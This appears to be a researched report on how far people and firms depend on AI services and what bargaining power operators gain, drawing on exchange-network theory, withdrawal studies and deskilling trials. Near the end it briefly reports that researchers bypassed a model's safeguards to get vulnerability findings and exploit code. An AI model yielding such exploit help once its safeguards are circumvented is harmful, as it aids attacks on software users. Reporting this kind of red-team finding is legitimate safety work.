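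They compare the equation with a model based on John Nash's theory of bargaining. When two people divide a euro, each first receives what they would have if the talks failed, known as the disagreement point, and they split the rest equally. If Ana could get 0.20 euros elsewhere and Ben 0.40, they would split the remaining 0.40, leaving Ana with 0.40 and Ben with 0.60. In a network, a trader's disagreement point is the best deal available from another neighbour, which depends on that neighbour's other options. In the bargaining model of the chain of five, Ben and Dan get the whole euro in their deals and everyone else gets nothing. Ben and Dan are also the strongest under the power equation, but the bargaining model puts Cleo level with Ana and Eva, which the equation does not.

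Bozzo and Franceschet also applied their measure to Europe's natural gas pipelines, treating countries as traders and cross-border pipelines as links. Norway ranked second for centrality but outside the top ten for power. Italy ranked third for power but outside the top ten for centrality, because it trades with countries that are weak in the network, such as Tunisia, Libya and Slovenia. Germany was near the top of both lists. The calculation ignored the direction in which the gas flows, so it treated buyers and sellers alike, and the researchers did not check the ranking against the prices countries paid.

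A study that ranked AI companies by how many important firms they deal with would measure centrality. It could give a high rank to a company whose partners could all manage without it, and a low rank to a small supplier whose customers have no alternative.

### Evidence from bargaining experiments

In 1983, Karen Cook, Emerson, Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi tested such networks in the laboratory. People in a network of five positions bargained with each other, and the most central position was not the strongest. The researchers also distinguished two kinds of connection between exchange relations. A connection is negative if a deal with one partner makes deals with others less likely, as in the chain of traders, and positive if it makes them more likely. When connections are negative, the most central position is not necessarily the most powerful.

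Later experiments examined how a good position in a network leads to better terms. Theories of exchange networks generally assume that people ask for more after making a deal and concede more after missing out on one. *Responses to Social Exchange and Social Exclusion in Networks* (1997) tested both assumptions and found that the tendency to concede after missing out was significantly stronger. In the chain, then, Ben's share would grow mainly because Ana and Cleo each offer him more after a round in which he dealt with the other.

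The form of exchange also matters. Most of these experiments let people negotiate binding agreements, whereas in reciprocal exchange one person does a favour without knowing whether the other will return it. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* predicted that people would use their power less in reciprocal exchange, and a laboratory experiment partly supported its specific predictions. *Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, 2016) reviews the experimental literature and identifies separate lines of work on structure, feelings such as cohesion, and game theory.

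Applying these findings to AI services requires care. A large company may negotiate its contract with an operator, but most people accept published terms or go without, so they neither bargain nor exchange favours with the operator. Laboratory participants who missed a deal could also make a better offer in the next round, whereas a customer who finds an AI subscription too expensive usually can't offer the operator anything beyond the listed price.

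### A formula for negotiation potential

The exchange models start from a list of who can trade with whom. Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi start instead from a dependence network, and in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* they define an agent's "objective potential for negotiation". For an agent $i$ that wants help with a task $s$, it is

$$OPN(i,s)=\sum_{l\in PS(i,s)}\frac{ObjDep(l,i,k)\cdot DoA(l,s)\cdot DoA(i,k)}{1+p_{sl}}$$

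The sum runs over the potential solvers $PS(i,s)$, the agents able to perform the task. For each solver $l$, the term $ObjDep(l,i,k)$ is 1 if $l$ needs $i$ for some task $k$ of its own, and 0 otherwise. The two $DoA$ terms, or degrees of ability, are the probabilities that $l$ will succeed at $s$ and that $i$ will succeed at $k$. The term $p_{sl}$ is the number of other agents that want something from $l$ at the same time and could offer it help in return. Falcone and Castelfranchi divide by $1+p_{sl}$ because they assume parallel requests make $l$ less available.

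For the example firm's tax returns, the potential solvers are the operators of A and B, and the task that each of them wants from the firm is payment. Suppose each operator has 999 other customers and everyone is certain to perform. The firm's negotiation potential is then

$$\frac{1\cdot 1\cdot 1}{1+999}+\frac{1\cdot 1\cdot 1}{1+999}=\frac{2}{1000}$$

The highest possible value is 2, the number of potential solvers that need the firm, so the firm has a thousandth of the maximum. If A drafted only 85 in 100 returns correctly, the result would fall from 2/1000 to 1.85/1000. For client queries, the sum includes only A's operator, so the potential is 1/1000.

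Another version of the formula includes only partners with whom negotiation could begin. The agent and the partner must both believe that the partner can do the task and needs the agent. If the manager didn't know that B could draft tax returns, B would drop out of the sum and the firm's potential would halve. If the manager and B's operator both wrongly thought that B could answer client queries, B would enter the sum but add nothing, because its real ability at that task is zero. The formula therefore leaves out bluffing, even though the firm might get a better price from A's operator if that operator also thought B could do the work.

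### Suppliers that can serve everyone at once

The division by $1+p_{sl}$ makes sense for people. If a thousand clients all want the same accountant this afternoon, most of them will have to wait. Software is different, because A can draft returns for a thousand firms at the same time, and the example firm gets no less help when another firm signs up. Without the division, its negotiation potential for tax returns is

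$$1+1=2$$

The firm's situation has not changed, but the assumption about capacity has moved it from a thousandth of the maximum to the maximum.

The formula doesn't show that the firm is as strong as it could be, because $ObjDep$ is either 0 or 1 and doesn't measure how much each operator would lose without the firm. An operator that would lose 0.1 per cent of its revenue counts the same as one that would go bankrupt. The firm's potential is 2 under this formula, but it would be 0.002 if each operator's dependence were weighted by the 0.1 per cent of revenue it would lose. Under the stricter definition of dependence, by which a party depends only on someone it can't replace, neither operator depends on this firm, and the potential is 0.

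The formula's assumption holds for money, since a fee paid to A's operator can't also go to B's. Suppose a thousand firms could each hire either operator to draft tax returns. A's operator then has a thousand possible payers, and two operators compete for each payer's money, so its potential is 1000/2, or 500. Applying the division to fees but not to software gives 500 for the operator and 2 for the firm. Applying it to both lowers the firm's figure to 0.002. The operator has the higher figure either way, but the full formula makes the ratio a thousand times larger by treating the software as scarce, which it isn't.

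The sum has two further weaknesses. Adding a second supplier increases the potential by the same amount as adding a tenth, although the second ends a monopoly and the tenth probably makes little difference. The sum also omits the cloud company C, because C doesn't draft tax returns and so is not a potential solver. If C could stop both A and B, the firm's score would be the same as if A and B had separate suppliers.

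The capacity problem also affects exchange models that allow each trader only one deal per round. *Connection and power in centralized exchange networks* (2010) distinguishes three types of connection. Under exclusion, a trader can deal with only some of its possible partners. Under inclusion, it has to complete deals with several partners before it benefits. Under null connection, a deal with one partner has no effect on deals with the others. *An Elementary Theory of Social Structure* (2013) includes these types, their combinations, hierarchy and the ordering of deals among the structural conditions that affect the use of power. Ben's power in the chain comes from exclusion, whereas an operator with spare capacity is much closer to having a null connection with its customers.

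In the bargaining model, Ben's power over Ana and Cleo depends on whether he can replace one with the other. In a chain of three with one deal per round, he can leave out either of them, so he takes the whole euro from whichever one he chooses. If he can deal with both, a deal with Cleo no longer replaces the euro he would make with Ana, so he and Ana split that euro equally. He and Cleo do the same. Ben still earns one euro in total, but Ana and Cleo now get half a euro each instead of nothing. With a thousand partners, he would earn 500 euros and each partner would still get half a euro. In this model, having many customers makes an operator rich but does not worsen any single customer's terms.

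An operator may still be in a strong bargaining position for other reasons. Suppose answering client queries with A is worth 40,000 euros a year to the example firm, and serving the firm costs the operator 2,000. An equal split of the gains would set the fee at 21,000. But an operator that publishes one price has good reason not to bargain, because a discount for one customer may lead others to ask for the same. If the manager believes the operator will never lower its price, the firm would be better off paying anything up to 40,000 than losing the service. A failed negotiation would also hurt the operator less than the firm. These advantages come from the operator's commitment to its price and the firm's lack of alternatives, and they would exist even if A had unlimited capacity.

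Exclusion can still work in the customer's favour. For tax returns, the example firm can give all its work to either of two operators, much like Ben between Ana and Cleo. A model with one deal per round predicts that the operators compete until the firm keeps nearly all the gains. This probably overstates the firm's advantage, because an operator that loses the firm's work still has 999 other customers and doesn't face a round without any deal, which is what made people concede in the laboratory. If the operators publish a single price, the firm's protection depends mostly on how many other customers would also switch.

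A shortage of computing capacity would bring back some of the competition between customers. If A's operator could serve only 900 of its thousand customers during the tax season, all thousand would compete for places, and the operator could favour those who paid more. Dividing by 1,000 would still be wrong, because nine in ten customers would get the full service, but it would now also be wrong to ignore the other customers.

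Inclusion creates a different kind of power, which comes from being necessary and not from having other people to serve. Suppose a company wants to launch a service worth 100, and needs a model from one supplier and computing from another. It bargains with the first supplier and pays it before bargaining with the second. By then, the whole 100 depends on the second supplier, so an equal split gives that supplier 50. The company expects this, so it has only 50 to divide with the first supplier, and each of them gets 25. If the company had needed only one supplier, it would have kept 50. The result would be the same even if both suppliers had room for any number of other customers.

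### Cycles of dependence and agreements

So far the calculations have taken it for granted that the parties can make a deal. The theory of dependence networks holds that a cycle of dependence makes this possible, since each party in the cycle can help one member and get help from another. Grossi and Turrini give this idea a precise form in game theory. In their definition, player $i$ depends on player $j$ in an outcome if $j$ is making the choice that is best for $i$, given what everyone else is doing:

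$$\text{for every alternative choice } \sigma'_j:\quad \sigma\succeq_i(\sigma'_j,\sigma_{-j})$$

Here $\sigma$ is the combination of choices that produces the outcome, $\sigma_{-j}$ is everyone's choice except $j$'s, and $\succeq_i$ means that $i$ likes the first outcome at least as much as the second. They call such dependence a "need for a favour". In a stronger version, $j$'s choice is best for $i$ whatever the others do.

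Their main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each decide whether to stay silent or confess. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's, and higher numbers are better:

| | Column stays silent | Column confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Row stays silent** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row confesses** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Confessing is better for each suspect whatever the other does, so the usual prediction is that both will confess and get 1. Neither does the other a favour in that outcome. If Row confesses while Column stays silent, Column does Row a favour and gets nothing back. If both stay silent, each makes the choice that is best for the other. Row and Column depend on each other, which forms a cycle, and both get 2.

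Grossi and Turrini call an outcome reciprocal if the players fall into separate groups, each of which forms a cycle of dependence. (A player whose own choice is best for itself counts as a cycle of one.) They prove that an outcome is reciprocal if and only if some reassignment of the players' choices would make it an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose Row decides what Column does and Column decides what Row does, while their payoffs stay the same. Row now makes Column stay silent, because this gives Row 2 instead of 0 if Row is silent, and 3 instead of 1 if Row is not. Column makes Row stay silent for the same reason, so the equilibrium is now for both to stay silent.

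The proof gives each player in a cycle control over the choice of the player it depends on. By the definition of dependence, that choice is already the best one for its new controller, so no player has a reason to change anything and the outcome is an equilibrium. Conversely, if some reassignment makes an outcome an equilibrium, each player must have no reason to change the choice it now controls. If we draw an arrow from each player to the original owner of that choice, the arrows form cycles, because each player controls exactly one choice and each choice has exactly one controller.

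One of their examples, taken from Rohit Parikh, involves a literal swap. Two horsemen race for a $100 prize that goes to the owner of the slower horse, so both hold their horses back and the race never ends. A passer-by tells them to exchange horses. Each rider now wants the horse he is riding to win, because then his own horse will be the slower one, so both ride as fast as they can.

People seldom hand over their choices so directly, and the theorem does not explain what makes them keep a bargain. A contract, advance payment or the prospect of future business can have a similar effect. Some of the players can also reach an agreement without the rest. Grossi and Turrini, in *Dependence in Games and Dependence Games*, extend the theorem to cycles within a group, whatever the players outside it do. In a version of the dilemma with three jurors, each wants a guilty verdict but would rather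 the others voted for it. If all three vote innocent, each gets 1. Two of them can agree to vote guilty and get 2 each, although the third then gets 4 without doing anything for them.

The example firm and A's operator face the same kind of dilemma. The firm would like its client queries answered for free, and the operator would like the fee without the cost of the service. If the firm pays and the operator provides the service, each does what is best for the other, so there is a cycle. The cycle exists at any positive fee. At 50,000 euros a year, the firm would lose 10,000 euros by accepting, but of the firm's choices, paying would still be best for the operator, and of the operator's choices, providing the service would still be best for the firm.

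Grossi and Turrini exclude such bargains as dominated. An agreement is dominated if some player or group could make a different one that leaves that player, or every member of the group, better off whatever the others agree to. The firm can decline to buy rather than lose 10,000 euros, and the operator can decline any fee below its cost of 2,000. This leaves every fee from 2,000 to 40,000 euros, and the theory does not narrow the range further.

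Where the fee falls in that range depends on the alternatives that Emerson began with. Suppose the firm kept a usable copy of its client history and B's operator offered to answer the queries just as well for 10,000 euros. The firm and A's operator would still need each other in the same sense, but the firm would no longer pay A's operator more than 10,000 euros.

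## How far do people depend on AI, as opposed to using it?

The amount the example firm would pay for client queries depended on how much it would lose without agent A, which was assumed to be 40,000 euros a year. Records of how often the firm used A would not show the real loss, so somebody would have to observe how the firm managed while A was unavailable. Researchers have a few such observations of real AI users, and far more statistics on use.

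### What usage figures count

In August 2026, 16 per cent of US employees used AI at work every day, 32 per cent used it at least a few times a week and 53 per cent at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page. Daily use was 44 per cent in technology but no more than 17 per cent in seven of the ten industries. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the US Census Bureau's latest figure for business use of AI as 25.0 per cent of establishments.

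The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any of their functions in the past two weeks (question reproduced in Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 2026). A bakery that asked a chatbot for one slogan therefore counts the same as a company whose agents answer every customer call. The measured rate of use also depends on whether firms are weighted by size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, reports that 18 per cent of firms were using AI around the start of 2026, or 32 per cent when weighted by number of employees.

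Finding information is among the most common uses of AI. Gallup found that 49 per cent of employees who use AI at work use it for search or research, and 51 per cent for writing and editing. In June 2025, 35.1 per cent of US adults said someone in their household had recently used AI to find information, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026). Only 4.5 per cent reported using it instead of hiring a person. Personal support is a much rarer use. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 per cent of messages.

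None of these figures measures dependence, because none records what the person would do without AI. The translator would rank above the traveller on these figures, and the example firm's clients, who need A's answers but never use A themselves, would not be counted.

One survey comes a little closer. The National CIO Review's *Workplace AI Growth Continues Despite Limited System Change* reports that 27 per cent of people who use AI at work told Epoch AI and Ipsos, a research group and a polling company, that it had replaced some tasks they used to do themselves. Another 21 per cent had taken on new tasks that they would not have done without it. The second group sounds less worrying but may contain more dependence. Someone who did a task until last year can probably take it up again, whereas someone who accepted it only because AI was there may never have been able to do it. (Or they may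 simply have lacked the time, which the question doesn't separate from lacking the skill.)

### Losing AI for a task

Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compares the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two days after the ban, but the researchers found no effect after that.

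The programmers probably recovered because they regained access to ChatGPT, though they may have learned to work without it. Google searches for VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, rose by about 52 percentage points in the days after the ban, and the researchers attribute the recovery to such workarounds. If they are right, the two bad days reflect how long the programmers took to get around the ban, and the later figures describe people who were using ChatGPT again.

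Other tools also remained available during the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant powered by OpenAI, still worked in Italy. Programmers could switch to Copilot or reach ChatGPT through a VPN, but either way they still relied on OpenAI's models. This resembles the example firm's tax returns, where either of two agents can do the work but both depend on the same company. The ban therefore tested how much programmers needed one route to OpenAI rather than OpenAI itself.

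*Beyond Code* (2025) studies the same ban but separates programmers by experience. Novices' output fell by 15.2 per cent, while intermediate and advanced users showed no significant change. The paper reports that novices had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, but it also finds that no group differed significantly from its pre-ban level once access returned, so the lasting loss is doubtful. Novices probably needed help that experienced programmers could do without. Lost skills can hardly explain the difference, because ChatGPT had been public for only four months. An agent that writes and tests a whole program takes over much more of the work than the chatbot of 2023 did, so losing access now might reduce experienced programmers' output too.

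In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to do without language models for four working days and to write in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. Little of the participants' work became impossible, but they postponed some tasks, dropped others and lowered their standards for the rest. One graduate student, who normally had ChatGPT revise her English e-mails to her professor, decided that they didn't have to be perfect.

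Another student did describe dependence in the full sense. She had never done her coding work without ChatGPT and doubted that she could. She said she would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due that week. Her remark points to a bias in any study that asks people to give up AI voluntarily, because those who would lose most have the best reason to stay out or pick a quiet week.

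Short interruptions can also understate or overstate the effect of losing AI permanently. A person who expects AI to return on Friday can postpone a task with almost no harm, so four days without it may understate the effect. But four days is too short to learn a skill, hire somebody or find another supplier, so the interruption may also overstate it.

### Losing a source of information

People who lose an AI source of information can often use a search engine, a book or a colleague instead, so dependence on AI for information should be weaker than dependence on it for tasks. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by Xiaoxue He, measures how much trading stops before people turn to those substitutes. It compares private investors' share trading in five-minute intervals during and outside ChatGPT outages. Trading volume was 5.6 per cent lower during outages, and the number of trades was 6.3 per cent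 lower.

He concludes that private investors make meaningful use of ChatGPT when they trade. The 5.6 per cent figure does not show how much each of them needs it, because it is an average over all investors, including those who never open a chatbot. If ChatGPT users accounted for a tenth of the volume, they would have cut their trading by more than half, but if they accounted for half of it, they would have cut it by only about 11 per cent. A missing trade also does not necessarily keep an investor from their goal, because waiting an hour may work just as well.

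Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, used the Italian ban to study professionals. During the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts did for the same Italian company. This comparison is strong because trouble at the company would have affected both groups. The paper also found that shares of Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI underperformed those of less exposed firms by around 9 per cent. That figure measures believed dependence, meaning what investors thought the firms would lose, and investors who had never seen such a ban had little evidence on which to base that judgement.

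The diaries from South Korea suggest that people may misjudge their alternatives to AI. After getting used to a single direct answer, participants found ordinary web searches laborious, and they dreaded asking other people. One avoided asking for fear of looking like a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions they could easily look up. When the study pushed participants to ask anyway, two of them found human help more useful than the model's. They had a good alternative but had overestimated the burden of using it, so their dependence was partly imagined.

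In the largest test, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 US ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, using a browser extension that blocked 36 services. Most participants used AI mainly for practical purposes. The two groups did not differ significantly in the hours they worked each day. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and had more in-person contact by 0.18 standard deviations. In 7.7 per cent of their written comments, participants described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

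These people still had human sources of help, which were in some ways better for them. But working the same hours doesn't mean they got the same work done, and the researchers did not measure what participants produced. The sample also largely excluded people who depend heavily on AI, because participants had to accept 40 dollars a week for giving it up, and anyone who expected to lose more than that would have declined. Of the participants who completed the two-week condition, 19 per cent broke the rules at least once, by their own account or according to the monitoring. Some of them may have met a task that they couldn't manage any other way, but the record of lapses doesn't show whether they used AI out of need or habit.

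### Coordination

The evidence is thinnest for coordination, where an agent schedules people, passes information between them or divides up their work. Gallup figures published by The Decoder show that in the third quarter of 2025, only 11 per cent of US employees who used AI at work used it for collaboration, compared with 42 per cent who used it to consolidate information. A year later, Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that most frequent users reported no change in how much they collaborate.

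Low use only partly explains the gap. Most studies that take AI away take it from scattered individuals whose colleagues keep it. That design suits translators or programmers, who can be compared with one another, but when an agent that coordinates a group fails, it fails for the whole group at once. Suppose the example firm let A arrange appointments with its clients' own agents. If A stopped, the manager could draw up the staff schedule by hand again, but she could arrange appointments only if the clients answered the phone. Testing her alone would not reveal this dependence on others. To measure it, researchers would have to switch an agent off for entire teams and count missed meetings, duplicated work and late deliveries. No published study seems to have done this.

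### Skills lost and skills never learned

Reliance becomes dependence when a person can no longer do the work without AI, or never learns to. The best-known field evidence of lost skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. After the software arrived, the doctors still did some examinations without it. In those, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 22.4 per cent of patients over three months, down from 28.4 per cent in the three months before it arrived.

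The doctors may have come to count on the software to direct their attention, but the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The centres carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been hurried. With the software running, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, less than they had found unaided a few months earlier. If lost skill were the only cause, the software should have made up for at least most of it. A different mix of patients or a heavier workload would lower the detection rate both with and without the software.

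Randomised trials avoid that problem, though they have mostly tested learners. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) divided nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students into three groups for mathematics practice: one with an ordinary chat assistant, one with a version that gave teacher-designed hints, and one without AI. The ordinary assistant raised practice marks by 48 per cent, but in a later exam without AI, the students who had used it scored 17 per cent lower than the group that had practised without AI. The hint-giving version raised practice marks by 127 per cent, and the students who had used it did about as well in the exam as the group without AI.

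*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found something similar among adults. Fifty-two programmers completed tasks with an unfamiliar software library, half of them using an AI assistant, and then all took a quiz without it. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time. Programmers who asked it to explain things did considerably better on the quiz than those who had it write the code, but they chose their own approach, so they may already have been keener to learn.

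Both trials concern skills that people failed to acquire, so they don't show that an accomplished mathematician or programmer would lose any. They also tested people soon after a few hours of practice, and the programmers could presumably have learned the library later if a job had required it. The important case for dependence is a workforce in which no one is ever required to learn such skills.

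Some evidence suggests the opposite. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support workers whose software suggested replies. When technical faults stopped the suggestions, workers who had been using them still handled conversations faster than they had before the tool arrived, and the gain was larger for those with more exposure to it. They had apparently learned from the suggestions, and by this measure they were less dependent after months of relying on the tool than they had been at the start.

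The differences between these results may be explained by what the AI left for the person to do. The support workers read each suggestion, decided whether to use it and saw how the customer reacted. The students with the hint-giving assistant still had to solve the problem, while those who could ask the ordinary assistant for the answer had little reason to work it out. An AI agent that completes a task with many steps and returns only the result is closer to the ordinary assistant. It is therefore plausible that agents will cause more skill loss than chatbots, but this is untested, because nobody in these studies worked with such an agent for months and then without it.

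### Attachment to one model

A person can also come to need a particular AI system because they are attached to it. For example, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, many users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels like home* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o, and others regarded it as a companion. Lai found that giving users no choice helped turn private complaints into a collective campaign.

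Attachment changes the structure of dependence by narrowing a person's goal, so that fewer partners can meet it. A lonely person who wants someone to talk to has several possible partners, including other models, but if they want to talk to GPT-4o specifically, no other model will do, however capable it is. The same is true to a lesser degree of someone who has spent years adapting their prompts to one model's behavior. Both people depend on a system that only its operator can keep running.

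Posts from a protest can't show how common such attachment is, because people who didn't mind the change had no reason to post. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still several hundred thousand people. The figure also leaves out anyone who missed the model but would not pay for it. No one measured how the attached users fared afterwards. Their dependence would have been real but brief if most of them had settled on another model within a month.

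### A model of thresholds and traps

The studies so far take a person's alternatives as given, but AI use could itself weaken the alternatives. If people take their questions and troubles to AI, they may see less of their friends, and then have fewer friends to turn to. Wang, in *Thresholds and traps in AI reliance*, explores this possibility with equations that resemble those for an epidemic. The model concerns AI as a source of advice and emotional support. It divides a population into casual users, a fraction $e$, dependent users, a fraction $a$, and people who rely on other humans, a fraction $h$. "Dependent" here means that AI has become a person's main source of support or a substitute for human support. A further variable, $R$, runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how much trusted and satisfying human support is available. These quantities change according to

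$$\dot e=\big(\beta_0+\beta_1(1-R)\big)(e+a)\,h-(\kappa+\delta)\,e$$

$$\dot a=\kappa e-(\gamma_0+\gamma_1R)\,a$$

$$\dot R=\rho h(1-R)-\sigma(a+\theta e)R$$

where a dot means the rate of change. In the first equation, existing users draw in new ones, and do so faster when human ties are weak. Casual users leave by becoming dependent, at rate $\kappa$, or by going back to people, at rate $\delta$. In the second, dependent users recover faster when human ties are strong. In the third, people who rely on each other rebuild those ties, and AI use wears them down.

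A small amount of AI use spreads through a population with strong human ties only if each new user brings in more than one other. Wang's first threshold expresses this as

$$\mathcal R_H=\beta_0\left(\frac{1}{\kappa+\delta}+\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+\delta}\cdot\frac{1}{\gamma_0+\gamma_1}\right)$$

The bracketed term is the average time a new user spends influencing others. With Wang's example values, a person spends 2.07 units of time as a casual user, has a 69 per cent chance of becoming dependent, and then stays dependent for 2 more units. This gives about 3.45 units of influence. Multiplying by $\beta_0$, which is 0.2465, gives 0.85, so each user brings in fewer than one other and AI use dies out.

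It may not die out if it starts from a larger base. When human ties have disappeared, dependence in the example lasts for 20 units of time instead of 2, new users arrive more than three times as fast, and the figure of 0.85 rises to 13.4. A large enough shock can therefore push the population into a stable state in which 26 per cent are casual users, 48 per cent are dependent and $R$ has fallen to 0.29. Wang calls this a trap. The second threshold is the point at which the trap first becomes possible, which in the example is when $\mathcal R_H$ reaches about 0.69. Between 0.69 and 1, the population recovers from a small rise in AI use but not from a large one.

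The third threshold concerns contact between groups such as classrooms or workplaces. Wang adds a term to $\beta_0$ for the influence of neighbouring groups, which is larger when the groups are more densely connected. In an example with 30 groups, this term raises the total from 0.85 to 1.13. AI use that would have died out in each group alone then spreads through all of them and ends in the trap.

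Nobody has measured any of the parameters, and Wang presents the values as an illustration. Some studies bear on a few of them:

| Parameter | What it stands for | Wang's value | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta_0$ | Influence of existing users when human ties are strong | 0.2465 | Surveys show growing use but not how much of it comes from imitation |
| $\beta_1$ | Extra influence when ties are weak | 0.60 | None found |
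| $\kappa$ | Move from casual use to dependence | 0.33 | None found; usage surveys don't record dependence |
| $\delta$ | Return from casual use to people | 0.15 | Two weeks after resuming AI, Zhao and colleagues' participants reported less use, but usage logs showed no significant difference |
| $\gamma_0,\ \gamma_1$ | Recovery from dependence without ties, and the extra recovery with them | 0.05, 0.45 | None found |
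| $\rho,\ \sigma$ | Rebuilding and erosion of human ties | 1, 1 | Zhao and colleagues found more human contact without AI, but their results don't yield either rate |
| $\theta$ | Harm from casual use relative to dependence | 0.50 | The fall in loneliness did not vary with daily hours of AI use, but was larger for people with older accounts |
| $\eta$ | Influence of neighbouring groups | 0.08 | None found |

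Whether there is a trap depends on the missing numbers. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 instead of 1, AI use erodes human ties half as fast and, with every other value unchanged, the equations no longer have a trap. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, human contact rose when participants stopped using AI, which supports the direction of the effect but doesn't distinguish a $\sigma$ of 1 from a $\sigma$ of 0.5. The experiment is also mild evidence against the trap, because participants who stopped for two weeks found people to talk to without much difficulty.

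Wang's model also calls for some caution because it assumes that the healthy state has no AI use and that every casual user weakens human ties to some degree. The equations cannot represent someone who uses AI to plan a dinner and then sees more of her friends. They also don't cover dependence on AI for tasks, though one could replace human ties with the number of colleagues who still know how to do the work. AI use would then reduce the number of people able to teach the skill, and recovery would slow as they retired. That version would need its own measurements.

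### Delegation without harm

People have given up skills for centuries without obvious damage. Few drivers can shoe a horse, and most accountants would be slow at long division. Oh and colleagues similarly interpret the gaps in their participants' work as signs of adaptation to a new tool rather than of decaying skill. One participant, the graduate student who stopped polishing her e-mails, said she was a researcher, not a developer, and saw no point in learning to code unaided. If AI does the coding reliably, she has more time for research, and a coding test would measure a loss that doesn't matter to her.

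This is a good argument that lost skills need not harm anyone, but it doesn't show that the people who lose them are independent. A driver doesn't need to know how to shoe a horse, but he does need petrol, and he depends on others to refine it. He is fairly safe because many companies sell it. Similarly, how safe the student is depends on whether she could switch to another operator for her coding tomorrow.

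Whether delegation is harmless also depends on who checks the result. An accountant who has forgotten long division can trust a calculator, which almost never gets a sum wrong. A doctor who uses software to look for growths still needs her unaided skill to notice the ones it misses. If that skill declines, she becomes less able both to work without the software and to judge how well it performs. The same applies to the diary study participant who called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug".

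A longer experiment could separate adaptation from lasting dependence. Researchers would give an agent to some experienced workers and not to others, remove it after a year, and test everyone on the same work after a day, a week and a month. If the two groups performed equally well within a week, the workers who had used the agent would merely have been out of practice. If a gap remained after a month, they would have lost an ability they could not easily recover. A third group could switch to a rival agent instead of losing AI. If its members did as well as before, they would depend on AI but not on any one operator. If they did badly, perhaps because the old operator had kept their history, that operator could raise its price with less risk of losing them.

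## Which dependence structures give AI operators and their suppliers leverage?

An AI operator has to be careful about its prices and terms if its customers can leave without losing their records or retraining their staff. Four structures make leaving harder or less useful. A customer may have only one source for what it needs, or several sources that all depend on one supplier. An intermediary may control what reaches the customer from everyone else. The customer may also be locked in because it would lose data, time or skills by switching. All four structures predate AI and the theory behind them is well established, but there is little evidence of AI operators using this leverage. The most revealing episode so far came in June 2026, when the US government forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

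### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) argues that the US government now in effect licenses the most powerful AI models. The government has not published its rules, so outsiders don't know which models they cover or whether companies may share those models with foreign governments. This licensing system took shape through an order to a single operator.

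Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend software against attack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

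On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all access to both models by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and revealed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. In Anthropic's own later tests, every model could produce the same exploit, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. According to a Reuters report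 in the Miami Herald, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a broader reason for the order, saying that military intelligence users in China or Russia might deploy the models.

The order was a letter that imposed a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. The Harvard Law Review notes that it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require one to. Anthropic objected publicly but complied, so the legal doubts did not help its customers.

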